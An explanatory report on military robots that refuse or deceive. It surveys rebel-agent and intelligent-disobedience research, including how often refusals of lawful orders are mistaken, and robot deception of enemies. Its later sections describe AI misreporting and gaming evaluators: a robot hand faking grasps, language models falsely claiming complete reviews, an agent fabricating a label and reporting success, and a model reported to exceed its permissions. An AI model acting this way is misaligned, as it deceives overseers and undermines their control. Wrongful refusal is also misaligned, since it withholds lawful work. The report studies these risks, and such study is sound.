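*The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017), by two researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory, defines rebel agents as AI agents that can reject or object to goals other people or machines give them. It names a commander among those whom an agent might refuse, but gives no battlefield example. Its reasons for refusing include ethics, safety and "self-actualization", as when an agent objects to a task from which it would learn nothing. A weapon that refused a lawful order for that last reason would be disobedient. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) adds that an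 agent might justify its rebellion "either sincerely or deceptively". It is hard to see why an armed force would want a weapon that could give deceptive reasons for refusing an order.

The laboratory also sponsored an experiment with simulated drones that refuse orders to spray herbicide. In *The Ideal Rebellion*, Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues (2018) put five drones and one operator on a grid of 100 squares containing invasive and endangered plants. The operator, also a program, sent drones to kill the invasive plants, but each spray killed everything within one square of the drone. A drone that saw an endangered plant in range objected, gave its reason and suggested other targets if it could find any. The operator then gave way or insisted, and if it insisted, the drone complied or refused for good. Both choices were made at random, with weighted probabilities.

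When drones refused more often after the operator rejected their objections, more endangered plants survived but fewer invasive plants died. Both figures differed by about 20 percentage points between drones that always complied after a rejection and drones that never did. How often the operator rejected objections made a difference of about 60 points, because whether a drone complies or refuses matters only after a rejection. When Boggs and colleagues scored the missions, refusal raised the score if saving endangered plants counted double, lowered it if killing invasive plants counted double, and made no difference if the two counted equally.

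The drones were programmed to protect plants, so it is unsurprising that they did. The more useful finding is that people must decide how much each outcome matters before they can say how often a robot should refuse. This resembles the governor's proportionality test, where people set the acceptable damage in advance, more than the prohibitions, which no military gain outweighs in Arkin's design.

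### Lessons from guide dogs

Some researchers take the guide dog as their model. Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command to cross the road when a car is coming, and call this intelligent disobedience. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes five steps for a robot that does the same. The robot keeps a standing goal, such as the handler's safety, works out what the handler wants now, and infers how the handler plans to achieve it. It then checks the plan against both goals and, if they conflict, proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or overrides the command.

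A robot that infers the plan behind an order can object early. A guide robot might suggest another route if the next turn is safe but leads to a dangerous crossing. A drone ordered to fly to a village might refuse because it infers that its commander intends to bomb the clinic there. But the drone would need a good model of its commander's intentions, and a wrong guess could make it refuse a harmless flight.

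*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's disobedience as a mathematical game. A leader proposes an action, and a follower obeys or disobeys. The follower can tell whether an action reaches the goal, causes harm or does neither, but the leader can tell only whether it reaches the goal. The follower scores +1 for refusing a harmful action and −1 for refusing any other. If a safe route to the goal exists, the best strategies for both players lead to the goal.

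If no safe route exists, the players are in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, where the follower prevents harm by repeatedly refusing, and the leader never reaches the goal. For a drone ordered to bomb a school, this is the right result. But the follower gains a point with each refusal, so it would prefer to enter a trap even when a safe route was available, unless the leader kept choosing actions that reach the goal. The game is purely theoretical: it has no human players, the follower never makes mistakes, and the surroundings don't change.

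A weapon also differs from a guide dog in whom its refusal protects. The dog protects its handler, who doesn't want to be run over, while a weapon that refuses to shoot prisoners protects people its commander wants dead. Mirsky recommends that researchers begin with settings where robot and human fully share their objectives, and only later turn to fields such as law enforcement. A commander giving a criminal order does not share the robot's objectives, so the guide-dog research offers the least help with such orders, where refusal matters most.

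### Munitions that abort without a target

Some munitions in service already call off attacks. Britain's Brimstone missile can search a set area for armoured vehicles with its own radar and destroy itself if it finds none. It only compares radar echoes with a stored description and follows an instruction its designers wrote for when nothing matches. This is not a refusal, because the missile would do the same whether the order was lawful or criminal. If it found a matching vehicle beside a hospital, it would attack unless the crew had excluded that area.

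To judge an order, a robot would have to consider what the attack would do and whether the reason for it justified the harm. Strictly speaking, Arkin's governor does not do this either, because people write its rules and fill in its damage table beforehand. But its rules cover more than the target, so unlike Brimstone's self-destruct rule, it can block an attack on a genuine enemy.

### Objections and replies

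A governor can apply its rules correctly only if the robot has perceived the scene correctly. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that even people struggle to tell soldiers from civilians when the soldiers wear no uniform. Arkin replies that future robots may be able to do this better than people in the confusion of battle. Arkin and colleagues add that a robot need not shoot in self-defence and can put civilians' lives above its own survival. For instance, it could wait for a suspected gunman to fire first.

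Waiting helps prevent mistakes that come from fear or haste, but it doesn't help a camera that cannot tell a farmer with a rifle from a fighter. A governor that relies on the same sensors as the targeting software also inherits that software's mistakes. If a governor had relied on Patriot's classification of the Tornado in 2003, it would not have identified the aircraft as friendly.

Commanders may also distrust a weapon that can refuse an order. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) calls the governor a bottleneck that could block many legitimate attacks and make a weapon militarily useless. Arkin intended the bottleneck, to require a second opinion before the robot uses lethal force. The delay this causes matters more for a gun defending a ship than for a drone that can circle for an hour.

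Wrong refusals are a more serious problem. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 orders to attack are unlawful, and a robot refuses 95 per cent of those but also 2 per cent of the lawful ones. For every 1,000 orders, it will refuse on average about 5 unlawful ones and 20 lawful ones, so four in five of its refusals will be mistakes. Officers who see this may start overriding the robot out of habit. Mirsky notes that a refusal that contradicts people's intuition can erode trust even when it turns out well, while Aha and Coman argue that trust can also grow after a rebellion, depending on its cause and how the agent handles it.

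An enemy who learns the rules can exploit them by parking missile launchers beside a cemetery or painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. Armies use these tricks against human soldiers too, but a program may apply exactly the same distance from a protected site every time, and the enemy can find that distance by experiment. Mirsky warns that attackers could also use the ability to disobey to make a system override its own safeguards, and suggests a second layer of protection. If refusing can only cancel an attack, the enemy can use it to stop the robot from firing but not to turn the robot on its owners, though soldiers who depend on it for cover could still die.

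Finally, somebody has to write the rules. The prototype forbade attacks "in proximity" to a cultural landmark, and a programmer has to decide whether that means 50 metres or 500. The law also has exceptions. For example, a hospital can lose its protection if fighters launch attacks from it. Arkin and colleagues hold responsible both the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code. They also bar the governor from using machine learning that people can't inspect and from changing its rules through learning during a mission, so that people can check the rules beforehand.

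Inspection helps against honest mistakes, but not against a government that wants to commit a crime. Soldiers have their own consciences, and some refuse to shoot even when their whole chain of command wants them to. A robot's governor enforces only the prohibitions its owners have left switched on, and those owners may be the people giving the unlawful order.

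## How do robots deceive an enemy?

The US military defines deception as misleading enemy decision makers and so causing them to take "specific actions (or inactions)" that help its own mission, according to *WiP: Deception-in-Depth Using Multiple Layers of Deception* (Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues, 2024). By this definition, a dummy missile launcher achieves nothing if the enemy believes it is real but behaves exactly as before.

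### Hiding the true and showing the false

The strategy writers J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley developed a standard theory of deception by studying tricks in war, magic, games and sport. They define deception as "the distortion of perceived reality", which people can achieve only by hiding something true or showing something false. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) notes that hiding and showing each have three variations, and that a deceiver typically combines several of the six. The examples in the table involve an armed ground robot.

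| Method | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (hiding) | Blends the real thing into its surroundings | A net hides the robot in a hedge |
| Repackaging (hiding) | Makes the real thing look like something else | The crew boxes in the gun, so the robot looks like a supply carrier |
| Dazzling (hiding) | Confuses an enemy who knows something is there | Smoke conceals how many robots are coming, and where |
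| Mimicking (showing) | Copies a real thing | A small robot plays the recorded sound of a tank |
| Inventing (showing) | Creates something that does not exist | The crew builds a plywood robot with a heater for an engine |
| Decoying (showing) | Draws attention to a false alternative | An unarmed robot drives noisily to one bridge while the armed one crosses another |

All six depend on what the enemy can perceive. A green net does nothing against an infrared camera if the robot's engine is warm.

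### Deceptions that a commander plans

Nearly all the deceptive machines that armed forces are known to have used follow a plan made by people. In January 1991, American forces sent several dozen target drones towards Baghdad. Iraqi crews switched on their radars to track what looked like attacking aircraft, and American aircraft then fired missiles at the radars. The American Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, a more elaborate version of the same idea, is a small missile without a warhead that flies a pre-programmed route and imitates the radar signature of a much larger aircraft.

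Russia sends cheap decoys such as the Gerbera, a drone made largely of foam and plywood, among the Shahed attack drones it launches at Ukraine. Some carry a reflector that gives them a much bigger radar echo. In September 2025, drones including Gerberas crossed into Poland, where NATO fighters shot down several.

These decoys work by using up the defender's ammunition. Suppose a city has 20 interceptors that never miss. If 20 attack drones arrive, the defenders can stop them all. But if 20 decoys that look the same on radar come with them, the defenders will on average stop only 10 of the attack drones.

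Defenders can't safely ignore the drones they recognise as Gerberas either, because Russia has put small warheads on some of them. Landsborough and colleagues describe a similar trick in computer security, called two-sided deception, in which defenders make decoy computers look more real and real computers look like decoys, so that a cautious intruder leaves the real ones alone.

None of these machines needs information about the enemy's beliefs. A decoy missile follows its route whether or not it fools a radar operator, so the commander who planned the flight is the deceiver.

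### A robot that decides when to deceive

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, and Alan Wagner tried to give this decision to the robot. In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) imagine a valuable robot at a military base that attackers are about to overrun. The robot must hide and mislead the soldiers who search for it. Wagner and Arkin borrow a broad definition of deception from biology, as false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. This definition covers camouflage and does not require any intention to deceive.

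In their program, a situation warrants deception if it meets two conditions:

- **Conflict.** What is good for the other party must be bad for the robot. Otherwise the truth would serve both of them.
- **Dependence.** The other party's choice must make a real difference to the robot. Otherwise the robot has nothing to gain by influencing it.

The program calculates a number for each condition from a table of both parties' gains and losses, then compares each number with a threshold. The result depends on where people set the thresholds. A purely competitive game scores 0.5 for dependence, below the stated threshold of 0.66, but Wagner and Arkin still list it as a situation that warrants deception. Of 1,000 situations they generated at random, 191 met the conditions, and those 191 accounted for all the benefit from deceiving.

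To choose a false signal, the program predicts how each available signal would change the searcher's beliefs, and picks the one that brings them closest to the false belief the robot is meant to create. This requires a model of the searcher. In a simulation with three corridors, the hiding robot could fake heat, sounds or tracks. It could first ask up to three questions about the searcher's sensors, which the searcher answered honestly. The hider escaped 78 per cent of the time without asking anything and 95 per cent of the time after three questions. Searchers with no sensors missed it about 66 per cent of the time, as expected from guessing. Searchers with sensors missed it more often, because they could pick up the false signals.

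Wagner and Arkin then tried the idea with small wheeled robots with webcams. The hider could go to one of three places, and coloured markers stood along the way. In ten practice runs to each place, it recorded which markers it tended to knock over. To deceive the seeker, it drove towards one place, knocked over the markers it usually hit on that route, and then turned off to another place. The seeker looked at the fallen markers and searched the place at the end of the false route.

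The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials. Poor driving caused all five failures. In two, the hider failed to knock over the red marker that would have laid the false trail. In the other three, it accidentally hit a marker that gave away its real position.

The hider's 75 per cent success rate is weak evidence that the deception worked. A seeker that picked one of the three places at random would miss the hider two-thirds of the time, and in about 30 per cent of experiments it would miss at least 15 times in 20. The hider's escape in all 13 trials in which it laid the trail correctly is stronger evidence, because random searching would produce that result only about once in 200 experiments.

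But the seeker's program treated fallen markers as reliable evidence and made no allowance for a trick. Wagner and Arkin acknowledge that, in general, a successful deception may only show that the victim was easy to fool. Their robots also treated each opponent as new, so the seeker could not learn from being deceived.

### Squirrels and bluffing birds

In *Robots that Need to Mislead*, Arkin describes a simpler method that he developed with Jaeeun Shim. Tree squirrels normally move between well-stocked food stores, but they start visiting empty ones when a squirrel that might steal from them is nearby. Shim and Arkin programmed simulated robots to do the same, and raiders took longer to find the stocked stores. Arkin calls the result unsurprising, and his summary gives no figures.

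A robot guarding ammunition could use the same rule, patrolling empty dumps whenever an enemy drone was overhead. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Learn Deceptive Behaviors from Squirrels* explains that deceiving someone normally requires imagining how they will interpret one's actions. The squirrel rule avoids most of that difficulty because a person has already worked out how to deceive the enemy, and the robot only decides when to do it.

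Arkin and Justin Davis also studied bluffing by simulating birds that mob a predator to harass it. A weak bird that joins the mob makes it look stronger but is easy to catch if the predator attacks. Bluffing worked best when the weak birds brought the mob up to the minimum size needed to drive the predator away. In smaller mobs, the fewest birds died when none bluffed. For an army, this suggests that adding unarmed robots to a column is worthwhile if they make the enemy withdraw, but may lead to more robots being lost if the enemy attacks anyway.

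The US Navy's research office funded all this work. Arkin cautioned that robot deception was still at an early stage, and that a robot would need a far more sophisticated model of its victim to keep up a deception beyond a single encounter.

### Choosing a route that misleads

An enemy who watches a robot move can often guess where it is going. In deceptive path planning, the robot chooses its route to make that guess wrong. Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina applied Bell and Whaley's theory to this problem in 2017, and a lot of later work builds on theirs.

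The observer usually assumes that a robot prefers short routes. For each possible goal, it calculates how many extra moves the robot would have made if that were the goal, by adding the moves so far to the shortest remaining distance and subtracting the shortest distance from the start. If the goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of goal *G* is

P(*G*) = e^(−extra moves for *G*) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all goals.

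Suppose a robot can move one square at a time up, down, left or right. Its real goal is three squares to the left and six up, and a false goal is three squares to the right and six up. Each is nine moves away. If the robot first moves left, it has wasted no moves if it is heading for the real goal, but two if it is heading for the false one, the step itself and the step back. The observer therefore gives the real goal a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−2), or 88 per cent.

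| Route | Total moves | Observer's belief in the real goal | Real goal becomes the likelier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 left, 6 up | 9 | 88% after one move, over 99% after three | After move 1 |
| 6 up, 3 left | 9 | 50% for the first six moves | After move 7 |
| 1 right, 6 up, 4 left | 11 | 12% for the first seven moves | After move 9 |
| 2 right, 6 up, 5 left | 13 | 2% from the second move to the eighth | After move 11 |

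Going straight up first adds no moves here and leaves the observer unsure. But an unsure guard may wait halfway between the goals, where the robot would run into it. Moving to the right first takes two or four extra moves, but it gives the guard a reason to stand at the false goal, six moves from the real one. If the guard sets off when the robot passes the halfway point, the robot has only three moves left and will arrive first.

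Masters and Sardina define the last deceptive point as the final place on a route where the real goal does not yet look more likely than every other goal. In all three deceptive routes, this is the square halfway between the goals. After that point, deception has little value, and the robot should head directly to its goal.

Liu and colleagues built two planners for robots that learn by trial and error. One picks moves that keep several goals plausible, and the other mixes in moves that make no sense for any goal. The second planner hid the goal better, but some of its routes were more than four times as long as the honest route, so a robot with a small battery might never arrive.

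The method also assumes that the observer is naive. A guard who expects a detour will treat a move to the right as a sign that the robot is going left. Liu and colleagues consider this a central difficulty, because a robot rarely knows how suspicious its observer is.

Recent work removes some of these simplifications. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) plans routes for several robots with limited resources and can vary the deception along the way, for instance by drawing the robots strongly towards the false goal at first and less strongly later. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) deals with an opponent who can intervene, and *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) deals with one who learns from repeated encounters.

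### When the pursuer knows about the trick

When an opponent expects deception, the problem becomes a game. *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) simulates a chase between two drones. The evader has 40 steps to reach a harbour at either Calais or Normandy, and its destination is hidden from the pursuer. The pursuer tries to finish close to the evader in order to interfere with its signals. The evader, in turn, lacks information about how well the pursuer can manoeuvre.

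Each drone updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule after every step. Suppose the pursuer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the evader is going to Calais, then sees a movement that is three times as likely from a drone bound for Calais as from one bound for Normandy. Its new belief is

(0.5 × 3) ÷ (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 75 per cent.

A second movement of the same kind raises it to 90 per cent.

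In the simplest version of the game, where the evader doesn't try to keep its distance from the pursuer, the evader heads for a point between the harbours and turns towards the real one about halfway through. Turning later would hide the goal for longer but make the final dash too demanding. The pursuer's belief about the goal wavers at first, then quickly settles on the right harbour. Even when false intelligence misled the pursuer at the start, it got close to the evader by the end. The pursuer also did better by acting on uncertain beliefs than by waiting until it was sure or following the evader's path.

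The pursuer also gained from deception when it had poor manoeuvrability and passed as agile, but not when it was agile and passed as clumsy.

Huang and Zhu measure the overall effect with what they call the price of deception. It is the players' weighted total cost when nobody has secrets, divided by their weighted total cost when they do, with a small constant added to both. Despite the name, a higher number means that secrecy is cheaper for the players as a group. For example, suppose the evader's cost is 60 and the pursuer's is 40 when everything is known, and secrecy changes these to 30 and 50. With equal weights, and ignoring the constant, the price of deception is

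(0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40) ÷ (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 50) = 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25.

The price can exceed 1, as it did in some of Huang and Zhu's simulations, because one side may save more through secrecy than the other loses. This measure makes sense for robots from different companies that share a road or a warehouse, but it is of little use to a commander, who doesn't want to keep the enemy's costs down.

### Do deceptive movements fool people?

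People remember tricks, even though they don't calculate probabilities as these simulated observers do. In an earlier study by Anca Dragan and colleagues, a robot arm moved in ways meant to mislead people about which of two objects it was reaching for. The movements deceived people the first time but not after they had seen them repeatedly.

Ayub, Morales and Banerjee tried to make deception last longer in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019). They showed 60 people a simulated robot that moved towards one of two targets 20 times. The robot could exaggerate its movement towards the wrong target, swing between the two, stay in the middle until late, or go straight to the real one. In some rounds it also switched targets at the last moment. Each person moved a slider towards the target they expected. For half of them, the program chose each movement at random. For the other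 half, it was less likely to choose movements it had already used.

People in the second group did no better than chance. Their average error stayed close to 0.5 on a scale from 0 (the slider was on the right target throughout) to 1 (it was always on the wrong one). From the fifth round on, they made significantly larger errors than the group that saw random choices. Once people had learned to expect deception, even a direct route could mislead them.

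Liu and colleagues got a similar result from 69 people who knew that a simulated agent might hide its destination. After a quarter of the route, their guesses were close to random. Early on, they even suspected the honest agent of deceiving them.

Both studies support the idea that a robot can mislead people about where it is going, but the participants had far less information than soldiers would. They watched dots or simple robots on a screen, most were young, and a wrong guess had no consequences for them. A soldier might know which bridge is worth attacking, call for a second drone, or shoot the robot without waiting to find out where it is going.

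### Ruses and perfidy

The laws of war permit a great deal of deception. The main rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It allows ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, but forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or requires them to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that trust. A typical example is pretending to surrender in order to shoot. The United States has not ratified the treaty but also bans treacherous killing.

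A drone that imitates a bomber on radar is a lawful ruse, because an enemy may lawfully attack a bomber. A drone that transmits an airliner's identification code to get close to soldiers and kill them would be perfidious, because it feigns civilian status. So would a robot that raises a white flag and then opens fire. A robot is probably allowed to lie still as if wrecked. Soldiers may not feign wounds to lure an enemy into range, because the law protects the wounded, but it does not protect broken machines.

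The line between lawful deception and perfidy matters more if the robot chooses its own deceptions. Soldiers hold their fire when they see an ambulance, so a system rewarded for surviving might learn that ambulance markings protect it better than any camouflage net. Perfidy requires an intention to betray, and if no person chose the disguise, it is unclear whose intention a court would examine. In Wagner and Arkin's program, the robot picks from a fixed list of false signals, which a military lawyer could check beforehand. They left open how a robot might learn new ones, and a designer who allowed such learning would have to exclude protected signs explicitly.

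### The risk to the robot's own side

Commanders may also worry that a robot able to deceive enemies could mislead its own side. Wagner and Arkin (2009) warned that people may judge a robot that deceives too often to be unreliable. In Ayub and colleagues' experiment, people who had watched 20 rounds of adaptive deception rated their trust in the robot at an average of 2.2 out of 7. Friendly troops who see a feint may also misread it and move to the wrong place.

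Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that a robot can use a model of what a person believes to explain itself to that person or to lie to them. They also discuss plans that hide a goal from one observer while making it clear to another, which is roughly what an army would want from a deceptive robot.

Wagner and Arkin's two conditions, conflict and dependence, can apply to friends as well as enemies. If a robot's score rewards an attack that its operator wants to call off, the robot is in conflict with the operator and depends on what the operator decides, so the program could class this as a situation that warrants deception.

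## Could a military robot deceive its own operators?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a fielded weapon deceiving its operators. Machines have often given their crews false information, but the known cases have ordinary explanations, such as interference or a broken radio. In 2003, for instance, a false track from a Patriot missile system misled a crew, but misleading them did not advance any objective of the software.

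The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that military robots don't deceive their operators, because a convincing false report from a drone would look like the record of a normal mission, and nobody would have a reason to investigate it. As with disobedience, the design of today's weapons is better evidence, since few of them seem to have software whose goals a false report could serve.

### What a deceptive report would look like

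Suppose an artillery unit sends a drone to check twelve houses for civilians before a bombardment. The drone's battery runs low after nine, but its software earns points only for completed missions, so it reports that all twelve are empty. The software's records show that it skipped three houses, and the false report earns a higher score than a true one would. If the drone had instead visited all twelve with an infrared camera that had failed unnoticed, it might have sent the same message because of a malfunction.

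In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) sort misleading reports into falsification, concealment and equivocation. They study agents built on language models, the programs behind chatbots, but their categories also fit the drone.

| Drone's report | What its records show | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "All twelve houses are empty" | It inspected nine | Falsification: an explicit false claim |
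| "Inspection finished, no civilians seen" | It inspected nine and left out the other three | Concealment of a known gap |
| "Image quality varied" | It had no usable picture of three houses | Equivocation about a known problem |
| "Nine houses empty, three not checked" | It inspected nine | Honest failure |
| "All twelve houses are empty" | It visited all twelve and registered no camera fault | Malfunction |

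Zhang and colleagues compare each report with what the agent had observed before writing it. They do not judge intent, so this comparison alone can't show that a false report served an objective. But each of their tasks comes in two versions, one with pressure that puts the agent at a disadvantage for telling the truth and one without. If false reports are more common under pressure, the agent's incentives probably contribute to them. Investigators could test the drone the same way, by running its software with and without points for finishing.

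### How training can reward a false appearance

If people reward a learning system for what looks right, it can learn to mislead them without anyone intending it. The standard example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software on people's judgements instead of a score written by a programmer.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains the method. The software first acts at random, and a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. A program then works out a reward that would explain the person's choices and trains the software to earn more of it. The person makes further comparisons where the program's estimate of the reward is least certain. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 pieces of feedback, which the evaluator gave in less than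 an hour.

In another task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the evaluators judge depth.

The hand did not need to know anything about the evaluators. At some point it happened to take up a position that looked like a grasp, people preferred those clips, and training made the position more common. Suppose real grasping succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts, while the misleading position works in 90 per cent. If evaluators approve anything that looks like a grasp, the trick earns 0.9 points per attempt and honest grasping earns 0.4. If they catch a share *c* of the tricks, the trick earns

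0.9 × (1 − *c*),

which is still more than 0.4 unless *c* is above about 56 per cent. If the hand could really grasp the object 80 per cent of the time, catching just over 11 per cent would be enough. Training is therefore most likely to produce a false appearance when the real task is hard and mistakes are difficult to see.

It is hard to tell from video whether a drone has destroyed a bunker. If a drone were trained on officers' ratings of its strike footage, it could learn to film from angles that make the damage look worse than it is. Public descriptions of fielded weapons don't mention this kind of training, so the example is hypothetical.

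The problem is harder to fix in text, where nobody can add visual cues such as white lines. Developers now commonly train chatbots on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects the people who check the answers. After the training, evaluators approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the task, but the answers were hardly more accurate.

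After the training, the models' wrong answers were more convincing. In one version of a reading test, evaluators accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers, up from 41 per cent before the training. The share of faulty computer programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' simple tests.

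Wen and colleagues used models that are small by today's standards, and in the programming task they trained the model with an automatic test instead of human ratings. Their evaluators had only three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and might have caught more errors with more time. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute, so the time limit hardly makes the result less relevant to combat.

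### What newer tests of language models have found

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, had language models play a party game in which the leader of a secret faction does better by lying about which side they are on. All 38 models lied at least once. This shows that the models can lie when a game rewards it, but it is weak evidence of how often they would lie elsewhere, because some models had as few as two trials and bluffing is part of the game.

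A test without such a reward is more informative. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payment service. Nobody pressed the models to lie, their tools worked, and all the files fitted into their working memory. The researchers then compared each final report with the log of what the model had opened. They leniently counted a file as covered if the model had seen even one line unique to it.

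The model did not cover every file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs its report was misleading, either claiming a full review (52.8 per cent) or failing to mention the gap (27.5 per cent). The model covered every file in only 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409, so at most 47 per cent of its claims of a full review were true.

Models that made false claims also missed deliberately planted defects about 1.8 times as often as models that had covered every file. Requiring a model to delegate work to other agents improved coverage, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete remained misleading. Anthropic acknowledges that one of its Claude models can pass on other agents' claims without checking them. Software that collects reports from a swarm of drones could have the same weakness.

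Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoid the question of intent. A model that says it has read everything may simply be careless about its own record, which is not deception. *DecepEval* (2026) comes closer to showing that incentives play a part. In one of its coding tasks, an instruction warned the agent that it would lose marks if it admitted that it had not changed the code. The agent understood the defect but overstated how much of the work it had done. But the pressure was crude, and most users would not write such an instruction.

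Zhang and colleagues ran nine models through 477 everyday tasks under various kinds of pressure. One task was to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another made its own "return label", sent it under the original filename and reported success. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task. Training on that score would reward fabricating the label, much as the evaluators in 2017 rewarded the robot hand.

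The rates vary widely between models and tests. Zhang and colleagues found no deception by Claude Opus 5 in the runs they could classify, but in the file reviews the same model falsely claimed complete coverage in 36 of 100 runs. The two tests measure different things, and the judge in Zhang and colleagues' study was one of the nine language models being tested. An armed force could not safely treat a good result on either test as proof that a model reports honestly in general.

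Developers find such behaviour in their own tests too. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The press reports do not name the evaluations or give any rates.

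Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* notes that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at handling complex jobs alone. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between a model that respects its limits and one that keeps working when a task gets hard. Armed forces would face the same trade-off, since they want drones that carry on when jamming cuts their link to operators.

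### Language models in military operations

The US military already uses language models in war, mostly to advise people. During the attack on Iran that began in February 2026, it relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, intelligence and planning software with Claude built in. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the system proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also assessed the results of strikes. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds that it recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

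The Trump administration had just ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months, after a dispute partly over fully autonomous weapons. In June a senior Pentagon official said the military had also used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, in strikes on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). Smyth and colleagues tested versions of both Claude and Grok, though not necessarily the ones the military used.

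America's opponents also use these models. In September 2026, CBS News reported Anthropic's claim that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces (*AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*).

Language models are also moving closer to use in drone control. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $100 million competition for software that lets a commander direct a drone swarm by voice. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a bid that placed OpenAI's software between the operator and the drones. People familiar with the matter said the software would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm or choose targets.

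Other competitors may go further. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that SpaceX and xAI were working on the whole project, whose later phases include finding and attacking targets. Several defence officials wanted generative AI only to translate commands. In November the Pentagon said it had advanced what appears to be the same programme (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026), but the announcement does not say whether the software uses language models.

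| Use of a language model | What a false report could affect | How people might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking possible targets | Whether a commander approves a strike | Analysts check the original images |
| Assessing the results of a strike | Whether a commander orders another | Analysts compare a second sensor |
| Translating commands for a swarm | Whether the drones have received the order the commander gave | The operator checks the drones' own signals |
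| Directing a swarm's attack | Whether the commander steps in to stop it | The operator needs a separate view of the drones, in time |

In translation and swarm control, a false report from the software would directly interfere with a commander's control of a weapon. If a commander said "bring them back" and the software told the drones to keep circling but confirmed that they were returning, the commander would have no reason to repeat the order. A model that only translates would be more likely to do this by mistake than for some gain. The risk of deception grows if the same model is also scored on completing the mission.

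When software ranks targets and assesses strikes, a commander still decides whether to use the weapon, but bases that decision on the software's output. If a model produced a false report that it had checked every target against a list of hospitals, when it had checked only half of them, the commander's approval would be a much weaker safeguard than it seemed. With about 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the war, there can't have been much time to repeat such checks by hand.

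There is no public evidence that a false report of this kind caused a strike in Iran. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that former officials say the AI-supported systems largely worked as programmed and that people may have been unable to keep up with them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, blames leaders who mistook the speed and number of strikes for progress towards victory. Outsiders can't check how well the software worked, but people can make poor judgements without any new kind of machine behaviour.

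### The allegations about the V-BAT

People can also deceive buyers about a machine, a risk armed forces have faced for much longer. In May 2026 Jacob Miller, a former product manager at Shield AI, filed a whistleblower complaint with the US Department of Labor about the V-BAT reconnaissance drone. According to Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers* (2026), the complaint alleges that during a test Shield AI told the Greek military the drone was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it.

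Miller also alleges that Shield AI falsified or removed data in its mishap reports, then used the altered data to help win contracts with the US Navy's aviation command and five other countries, including Japan and Ukraine. The published account does not establish that these allegations are true. Miller is suing the company, which he says dismissed him for raising safety concerns. Shield AI told Reuters that it could not comment on ongoing litigation, but said "We believe these claims lack merit" and promised to defend itself vigorously. It also defended the drone's performance and said it had a strong safety record.

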